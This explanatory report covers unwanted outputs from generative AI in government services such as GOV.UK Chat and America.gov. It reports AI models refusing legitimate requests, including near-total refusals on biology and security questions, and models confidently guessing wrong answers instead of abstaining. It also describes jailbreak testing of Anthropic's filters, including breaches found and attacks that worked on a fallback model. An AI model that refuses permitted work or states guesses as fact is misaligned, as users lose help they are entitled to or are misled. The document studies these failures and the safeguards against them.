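# Preventing unwanted outputs from generative AI, and how much failure is acceptable in public services

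## What counts as an unwanted output, and how failure rates are stated

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material in response to a request. The systems that governments use to answer questions or prepare papers mostly run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text by training on very large collections of writing. In the United Kingdom, GOV.UK Chat uses the government's published guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits and visas, and the Home Office uses two generative tools in its asylum casework. The US federal government launched a chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026.

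All generative AI systems sometimes produce unwanted outputs, which are outputs the system should not have produced by the standards of its developer, its deployer or the law. They include false statements and answers that leave out something the person needed to know. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, such as a government department, uses it in a service. For GOV.UK Chat, the developer is the AI company Anthropic, which decides how to train the model. The deployer is the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. It decides which documents the model can draw on, which questions it may answer and what checks an answer must pass before anyone reads it.

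Developers do not claim to have solved the problem of unwanted outputs. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, interviewed eight leading developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and read what they publish about their models. GAO reported that developers recognise their models are "not fully reliable" and that users should exercise some judgment in accepting their outputs. It added that the companies may not advertise these limits when they release a new version. GAO listed the industry's usual precautions, such as benchmark tests and monitoring after release, but did not evaluate whether they work, so its report does not show how often the models fail. A later GAO report, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, calls assessing the safety of generative AI "inherently challenging" because even the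 designers do not fully understand how the systems generate their outputs. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but deployers still acknowledge that the systems are not fully reliable. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service's data scientists describe two layers of safety checks and say that no application of this type is "completely foolproof".

### Why the same request can succeed once and fail later

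A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. A setting known as the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

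P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Suppose the answer to a question about benefits depends on a single word, and at a temperature of 1 the right word has a probability of 95% and the wrong word 5%. About one run in twenty will be wrong, even though the question and the model stay the same. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities, from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, so the error occurs about once in 362 runs. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely token, and the error disappears. If the wrong word had been the more likely one, the error would instead occur every time.

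Even at zero, a model can give different outputs for the same request. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeated identical requests at that setting. The small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs, and a small Llama model did so in about 9%. The outputs shared most of their words, so many of the differences were probably cosmetic. Small changes to the request raised the figures to 57% and 27%.

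Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the total very slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and so the text that follows. One correct answer in a test therefore shows only that a system can answer correctly, and testers have to ask the same question many times to measure how often it does.

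### Kinds of unwanted output

The most familiar kind of unwanted output is the false statement. When the British Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat whether giving a house to a sister would incur capital gains tax, it answered that it would not. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Officials can also pass such statements on. Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) collects five cases in which AI inventions embarrassed governments.

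Harmful omissions are harder to spot, since every sentence in the answer may be defensible. LITRG also asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating costs. It answered no. That is right for a person with no other income, but the test is total taxable income, and LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* gives the threshold as £35,000. A pensioner with another £5,000 of taxable income would be over it. The answer also suggested checking and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

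Most public argument about AI safety is about dangerous or illegal content. GAO's examples include instructions for making weapons and explicit images of a real person who has not agreed to them. In a government service, such content tends to come up when someone tries to get it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people tried 508 times during two public pilots to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and that its safeguards stopped every attempt.

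Unfair or biased treatment often cannot be seen in a single output. For example, if the Home Office tool that summarises asylum cases were to drop more detail from women's accounts than from men's, any one summary would just look short. Someone would have to compare many summaries, sorted by sex, to find the pattern.

An output can also count as a failure because it breaks the deployer's own rules, even if it is accurate and lawful. The Government Digital Service requires GOV.UK Chat to be "grounded", meaning that its responses must strictly follow the GOV.UK pages retrieved for the question. A correct answer that the model supplied from its training, with no support in those pages, would fail this requirement.

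### Who decides, and the cost of refusing

People can differ widely over which outputs are unwanted, as the first two days of the America.gov chatbot showed. On its first day, 29 September 2026, it contradicted President Trump by answering that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that it was declining "political questions" before the launch event had ended, including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges. The next morning Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked who had won and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas who asked was told that Biden had. By the time Lotz's article appeared, Lotz was getting answers again.

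David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question might be so close to "too political" that chance decides whether it counts as such. The service also runs on two different models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and it may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could play a part but thought the safeguards might also be pushing answers towards what the president's party wants. Outsiders cannot tell which explanations are correct without details of the configuration.

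Knowing the cause also doesn't settle which output was the failure. If the deployer bars the service from political commentary, and that includes election results, then the answer about 2020 broke the rule and the refusal was correct. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes Senator Adam Schiff, who welcomed the same answer as a straight one. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. Two people reviewing the same conversations could therefore count opposite outputs as failures, so anyone reporting a failure count has to state whose standard it is based on.

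A false refusal, in which a system refuses or blocks a legitimate request, is also a failure. Published accuracy figures tend to leave false refusals out, even though a chatbot could avoid every false statement by refusing every question. To its credit, the Government Digital Service reports both that 90% of GOV.UK Chat's answers are accurate and that the system answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the two figures describe the same mix of questions, about 79% of legitimate questions get an accurate answer. The service says it prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. That is a reasonable choice for tax and visas, but somebody who gets no answer may telephone a helpline or give up.

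### Rates, units and severity

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The rate means little unless readers know whether each opportunity is an answer, a conversation, a user or a deliberate attack.

Let p be the chance that a single answer fails. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, and if the answers are independent of one another, the chance that n of them in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what is left over:

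1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on average once per 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one failure is under 10% in 100 answers and about 63% in 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In 10,000 answers, a failure is almost certain. A developer who calls failures very rare and a minister who expects one within a week may therefore both be right about the same system.

In GOV.UK Chat's second pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, a little over four each. If 10% of answers are inaccurate, a person who asks four questions has a 34% chance of receiving at least one inaccurate answer (1 − 0.9⁴). The same performance could therefore be described as one inaccurate answer in ten or as about one user in three receiving an inaccurate answer. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, put the app's registered users at 563,000 in May 2026. If each of them asked one question,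 about 56,000 of the answers would be inaccurate at that rate.

These sums assume that failures are independent, but real failures cluster. If a service stores a wrong answer and reuses it for two hours, everyone who asks that question during that time gets the same mistake. A model that has the rule on gifts wrong may fail nearly everyone who asks about gifts but nobody who asks about passports. The rate also depends on what people ask. LITRG's tests, which used a much smaller sample and covered only tax, pointed to accuracy below 90%. The rate can also change between trial and daily use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical investigation by a digital rights campaign, found higher error rates in spot checks of the Home Office's live case summaries than in the pilot. None of the 508 deliberate attacks on GOV.UK Chat succeeded, which is encouraging but doesn't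 prove that such attacks never will.

A failure rate does not measure how serious the failures are. The Government Digital Service's assessors mark an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, so the remaining 10% includes answers that covered only part of a question as well as answers that could cost someone money. A study of seven consumer chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 measured inaccurate answers and potentially misleading ones separately. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, while 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about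 a deadline, causing them to miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A public body has to judge the residual risk, which is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. This risk can change independently of the model's failure rate. For example, a wrong opening line does more damage when readers trust the source too much to follow the link beneath it. Such trust is a particular problem for governments. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) notes that some users dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because the chatbot carried the GOV.UK name. The harm also depends on the task. An error rate that would be a nuisance in a tool for finding forms could, in asylum summaries, lead to someone being sent back to the country they fled.

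### The two disputes

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how far unwanted outputs can be prevented. Optimists think better training, combined with filters on requests and answers, can make harmful outputs rare. Some people think a model can be trained to decline to answer when its confidence is low, while others think some false answers are unavoidable. Sceptics about security think no safeguard can stop every determined user. Others think prevention depends on the service around the model rather than the model itself, including the documents the model draws on and the actions it can take.

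The other dispute is over how much residual risk a public body may accept. Some argue that the body should set a fixed limit before the system goes into use and keep to it. Many others argue that it is fairer to compare the AI with the staff and services it supplements, since they also make mistakes. Lawyers and rights groups often care more about whether a person can find out that AI was involved, get reasons and challenge the result, whatever the failure rate. The strictest position is that some failures are serious enough to bar a model from government use, however rarely they occur.

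## The case that training and filtering can make harmful outputs rare

Developers who expect harmful outputs to become rare select a model's training data, train the model to behave well, and then add filters to catch what the training missed. Most of their published evidence concerns dangerous content, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and is less relevant to wrong answers about tax or benefits.

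### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Before training a model, developers can filter out documents that teach dangerous skills, such as making weapons, so that the model is less able to explain them. This appeals most to developers who publish their models for anyone to download. People with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, but supplying the missing knowledge would be much harder.

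*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering by training language models from scratch, with and without material related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this retraining for far longer than models protected only by later safety training, and they did no worse on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a request or fetched by a search tool, so data filtering offers less protection in a service that uses search.

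The developer also has to decide what to remove before an expensive training run, and correcting a mistake may mean training again. A public health laboratory might want some of the knowledge the filter removed. Filtering helps only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, because a model can write a threatening letter or a biased summary of somebody's asylum case without having trained on rare documents.

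### Training on human or AI feedback

The next step changes how the model behaves. In training on human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, known as a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

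P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a reviewer has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 95% chance. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If reviewers reliably prefer a refusal to a set of weapon instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse. With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers using written principles, which is cheaper and lets the developer cover many more cases.

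Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that paid workers choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic also trains its models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

Feedback makes harmful answers less likely, but the model usually keeps the knowledge needed to give them. It may also learn to react to superficial features of a request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites recent research finding that safety built around refusals can be "shallow and brittle". New models also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did. The company reduced the problem with safety instructions that it adds to every conversation on its website, but a department that builds its own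 service would have to write its own instructions.

Training a model to be more helpful can make it less safe, and vice versa. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of models on computer security tasks, without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often.

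### Training a model to reason about a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules in a safety policy directly, whereas a model that learns from comparisons has to infer the rules behind them. The model first sees a request alongside the relevant part of the policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output is a failure, picks the examples that apply the policy well. The developer trains the model on those examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the policy. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding answers that the judge approves.

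This should help most with requests the training examples did not cover. Someone asking how to find a person's home address might be serving court papers or stalking a former partner. A policy can explain the difference, while sample refusals may teach the model only that addresses are risky.

The extra reasoning takes time and computing power on each request, and someone has to write a policy good enough for the model to reason from. Unsafe behaviour can also survive the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of this behaviour to the base model (the model before safety training) and proposes correcting it when the model answers.

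### Replacing flat refusal with a safe partial answer

An honest visa applicant and a forger could both ask, in exactly the same words, what immigration officers look for in a bank statement. A model that can only comply or refuse will either help the forger or turn the applicant away, because it can't distinguish them from the request alone.

OpenAI's alternative is to assess the model's answer instead of the user's intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing to a safer option. In the visa example, the model could explain which months the statement must cover and warn that false documents can lead to a ban, while leaving out how officers spot forgeries.

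The researchers compared GPT-5, trained this way, with the older o3, trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and much more helpful. Its failures were also less severe.

The developer still has to decide how much detail is too much, and a grader that misjudges this will reward answers that help the forger. A partial answer can also mislead an honest user who takes it for a complete one. In a public service, this would replace a false refusal with a harmful omission, unless the system made clear that it was withholding something. *ALTSTEER* takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal where one is needed and steering the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

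### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a rule or second model that checks a request or an answer and can block it. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model, which helps when a new threat appears. Deployers can also run their own. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models that classify content against a policy the deployer supplies.

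The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers wrote a list, called a constitution, of the kinds of content to block and allow, and had a language model generate many examples of each. They trained two filters on these examples. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid), 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

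*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system was hard to use in a product because it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Its answer filter also checked each answer without the question, so it could pass an answer that seemed harmless by itself but was harmful in context.

Their first improvement was a single filter that reads the answer together with the question. It caught more attacks but took 50% more compute to run. They then used two stages, in which a filter that needed little compute screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. Because the first filter never refused an exchange itself, it could be set to flag anything doubtful.

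The final version replaces the cheap filter with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. In training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not make a whole answer count as harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. When the probe flags an exchange, a second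 filter checks it and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight.

To test each version, Anthropic paid people to try to make it answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious breach when a single method of attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An LLM graded the answers.

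| Version | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

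The fall in cost is the most solid result. If the older filters add 23% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

The evidence on breaches is encouraging but thin, because the newest version's rate is based on a single breach. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four breaches on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. Nobody found an attack on the newest version that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the paid programme found such attacks on the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed considerable effort and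 automated tools.

### What filters cost legitimate users

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and lets one through. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only about one blocked request in eleven was harmful.

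A stricter setting refuses more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose it raises the catch rate to 99.5% and doubles the false refusals to 0.2%. For every million requests, it would stop an average of 0.5 more harmful ones and refuse another 1,000 legitimate ones. That might be justified if the harmful request could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for an offensive joke.

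A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. If one request in 1,000 concerns biology and the filter blocks half of those, it refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, but biologists will find the service close to useless. Something like this happened to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with broad filters on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester saw refusals on nearly 100% of questions in those two fields. On a test of long, complex tasks, the model refused about 35%, and the filters flagged ordinary science questions.

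Anthropic has since loosened the filters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The filters still caused problems in the next version, Fable 5.1. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in which Anthropic measured their effect. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computing, than the same model with looser filters, even though the lost tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

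Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that the filters will keep blocking some harmless uses. A wider margin may be right for a model sold to the public worldwide. A public health agency or a cyber defence team would want different settings, and Anthropic offers vetted organisations the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos.

Fable's filters can send a blocked request to an older model instead of refusing it, so the user may still get an answer. But paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. A deployer therefore has to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main model.

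### How much protection layers add

No developer expects one safeguard to catch everything, so they combine several. OpenAI describes trained refusals, then filters, then later analysis of usage to find and stop abusers. GOV.UK Chat has layers of its own. The chance that a harmful request gets past two filters is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests, or one in 400, get past both. If the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. If the filters miss exactly the same requests, 5% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates is assuming that the misses are independent, which is the most favorable of these three cases.

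Filters that learned from the same examples in the same way tend to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Two language-model filters tended to rank the exchanges alike, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe's rankings differed more, apparently because it uses the main model's activations as well as the text. Pairing the probe with one of the filters worked much better than either alone, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

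How the filters are combined also affects the error rates. If either of two filters can block a request, harmful requests have to get past both, but the false refusals add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.1% could together block 0.2%. Anthropic's two-stage system instead uses the second filter only on exchanges that a probe flags. In a million exchanges, the probe flags about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. This keeps false refusals low, but the second filter can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe has passed.

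SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found a case in which filters made up for a model's failure to refuse. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when the filters were switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests without filters. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all the requests. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused them all even without filters, and released the model on 17 November.

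Optimists can fairly count this as a success, since the filters worked when the training failed, and OpenAI fixed the fault before the public had access. It also shows why testing the finished product is not enough. A department that tried those requests on the complete system would have seen every one refused and could not have known that only the filters were working.

### The rates in system cards

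System cards are the main place where developers report how often their models respond harmfully. The figures are hard to compare because each company measures something different.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction. Every request in the test is a deliberate attack, so the result does not mean that 8.5% of ordinary answers are harmful. OpenAI also says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, and the trade-off between them is less rigid than it looks for a single filter.

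Anthropic measures harmful responses as a share of test requests with a harmful purpose, and false refusals as a share of harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also runs longer test conversations. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, which describes the results in words, Anthropic says the model rarely refused harmless requests. It gave harmless responses to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, Anthropic says, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance.

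Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model than the others here, gives only changes from the previous version. The result of its automated test of written answers changed by 0.10 percentage points. The two models are therefore about equally safe by Google's measure, but the card doesn't show whether they break Google's policy once in 100 test answers or once in 10,000. Google describes the model's unjustified refusals as low.

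Progress between versions has been uneven. In addition to the slips at Anthropic, OpenAI said that both of its new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A department that approves one version of a model therefore cannot assume that the next will be at least as safe.

### Rare, not zero

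Developers claim less for their safeguards than critics sometimes suggest. Cunningham and colleagues, who built some of the strongest published filters, write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. Optimists argue that several imperfect safeguards can make serious harm rare enough to accept, with drawbacks that users will tolerate. Falling filter costs and better results on OpenAI's jailbreak tests support this argument. Security specialists reply that a patient attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

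Another objection is that the rates come from tests the developers chose. The company usually picks the requests, decides what counts as harmful, builds the system that grades the responses and selects the results to publish. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. In 2025 Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, had called the safety information in Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". OpenAI conceded a related point in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that seeing no failures in its tests of whether a model behaves as intended "does not establish reliability across settings".

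Outside testing answers part of the objection. SecureBio found a significant fault, and OpenAI acted on it within days. But outside testers usually depend on the developer for early access and for versions with the safeguards switched off.

Tests chosen by developers can also overstate or understate a model's risk. A set of difficult jailbreaks will make a model look worse than it would in daily use, where few people attack it, but will miss any harm that nobody thought to include. Even a well-designed test of weapons questions does not measure how often a Home Office asylum summary will leave out the detail that decides the case.

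## The dispute over whether false answers can be eliminated

A filter can often recognise an answer about weapons by its subject, but a false answer about tax has the same subject and tone as a true one. To avoid giving a false answer, a system must either have the right information or decline to answer. Several groups of researchers have published proofs that language models will always produce some false statements. Others reply that models still do so largely because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved one of the main theorems supporting the first position, then co-wrote the paper that argues for the second.

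### Facts that appear only once

Language models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining, which produces the base model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model that predicts text well will make things up, even if every document it learned from is true.

Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rules behind it.

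The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A base model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with about that probability.

Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a meal that appears nowhere else in it. A statistical method devised by Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate that about half of all new lunch reports will describe a meal missing from the training data. To match real text, the model has to give about half its probability to unseen meals. It cannot distinguish the real ones from invented combinations of person, food and restaurant, which are far more numerous. About half of its lunch reports will therefore be false.

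In symbols, let n be the number of training documents, and let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. Let C be the model's miscalibration (zero if it is perfectly calibrated), F the number of true facts of this kind and W the number of plausible false ones. With a probability of at least 99%, the share H of the model's statements that are false satisfies:

H ≥ M − C − 300F/W − 7/√n

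The last two terms are nearly zero when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The proof assumes that the documents are true and independent of one another, that each contains at most one such fact, and that the world doesn't change. These assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. The proof also assumes that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, which makes the task harder. If people ate the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the habit and be right more often.

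The theorem suggests that a public service can expect more errors about a benefit's exception for a small group, which may appear on one page, than about its standard rate, which may appear on thousands. But rare facts are probably not the whole explanation for errors. Models also invent references to published works, which the theorem gives no reason to expect, because such works usually appear many times. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

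*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions from the theorem: calibrated models must produce some falsehoods, and they do so at a rate close to the share of facts missing from their training data. The second is hard to apply. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the weight of each term in the formula varied considerably with the model and the data, so counting rare facts is not enough to work out a chatbot's failure rate.

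### Correct answers chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion without assuming calibration. They treat a language model as a computable function h, a procedure that always returns an output for any question s. Another computable function, f, gives the one correct answer to each question. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one question s differs from f(s).

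Their theorem is that for every model there is some f on which the model is wrong about infinitely many questions, however long its training lasts. If hⱼ is the model after j training examples:

for every h there is an f such that, for every j, hⱼ(s) ≠ f(s) for infinitely many s

The proof defines the correct answers after fixing the model's answers at every stage of training. List the stages as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let the correct answer to s₀ be anything except h₀'s answer. Let the correct answer to s₁ be anything that neither h₀ nor h₁ gives, and continue in the same way. Then h₀ is wrong about every question, h₁ about every question from s₁ onwards, and h₂₀ about every question from s₂₀ onwards. However long training continues, the model is still wrong about every question from some point in the list onwards.

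This proves that for any given model there is some set of correct answers that it would get at least partly wrong, but not that the rules on child benefit are such a set. The problems that Xu and colleagues identify as risky are mostly in mathematics and logic, and many take too long to compute. One example, which a benefits chatbot would not need to solve, is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are about 1.1 quadrillion such strings when n = 50.

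A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and proves a stronger version, in which every model fails on the same set of correct answers. But it argues that the errors can have a negligible probability. Suppose half of all users ask s₀, a quarter ask s₁, an eighth ask s₂ and so on. If h₂₀ is right about only the first 20 questions, it gives a wrong answer to about one user in a million.

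Much of the dispute depends on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) treats silence and refusal as failures. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, so no output can satisfy the request. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models with outside help such as a database. A definition that does not count refusals as errors is more useful to a deployer, because refusing an impossible request misleads nobody.

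### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem on rare facts to cover questions and abstention (declining to answer because the system is not confident enough). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

But they argue that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the listed answers are correct, the program never states a falsehood. It would predict ordinary text very badly, so the theorem about calibrated predictors doesn't apply to it.

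The training that follows pretraining could in principle teach a model to abstain in the same way, but models often guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes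 a similar pressure in training on human feedback. Reviewers often prefer confident, fluent answers, so the reward model can score a plausible invention above "I don't know".

Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek's R1, a better model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one, without having to abstain.

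### Making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −x. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)x

A tester who wants the model to answer only when p is above some threshold t should choose x so that answering at exactly p = t earns nothing, the same as abstaining. This requires t − (1 − t)x = 0, which gives:

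x = t/(1 − t)

Answering then raises the expected score when p is above t and lowers it when p is below t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. A threshold of zero is ordinary marking, under which the model should always guess.

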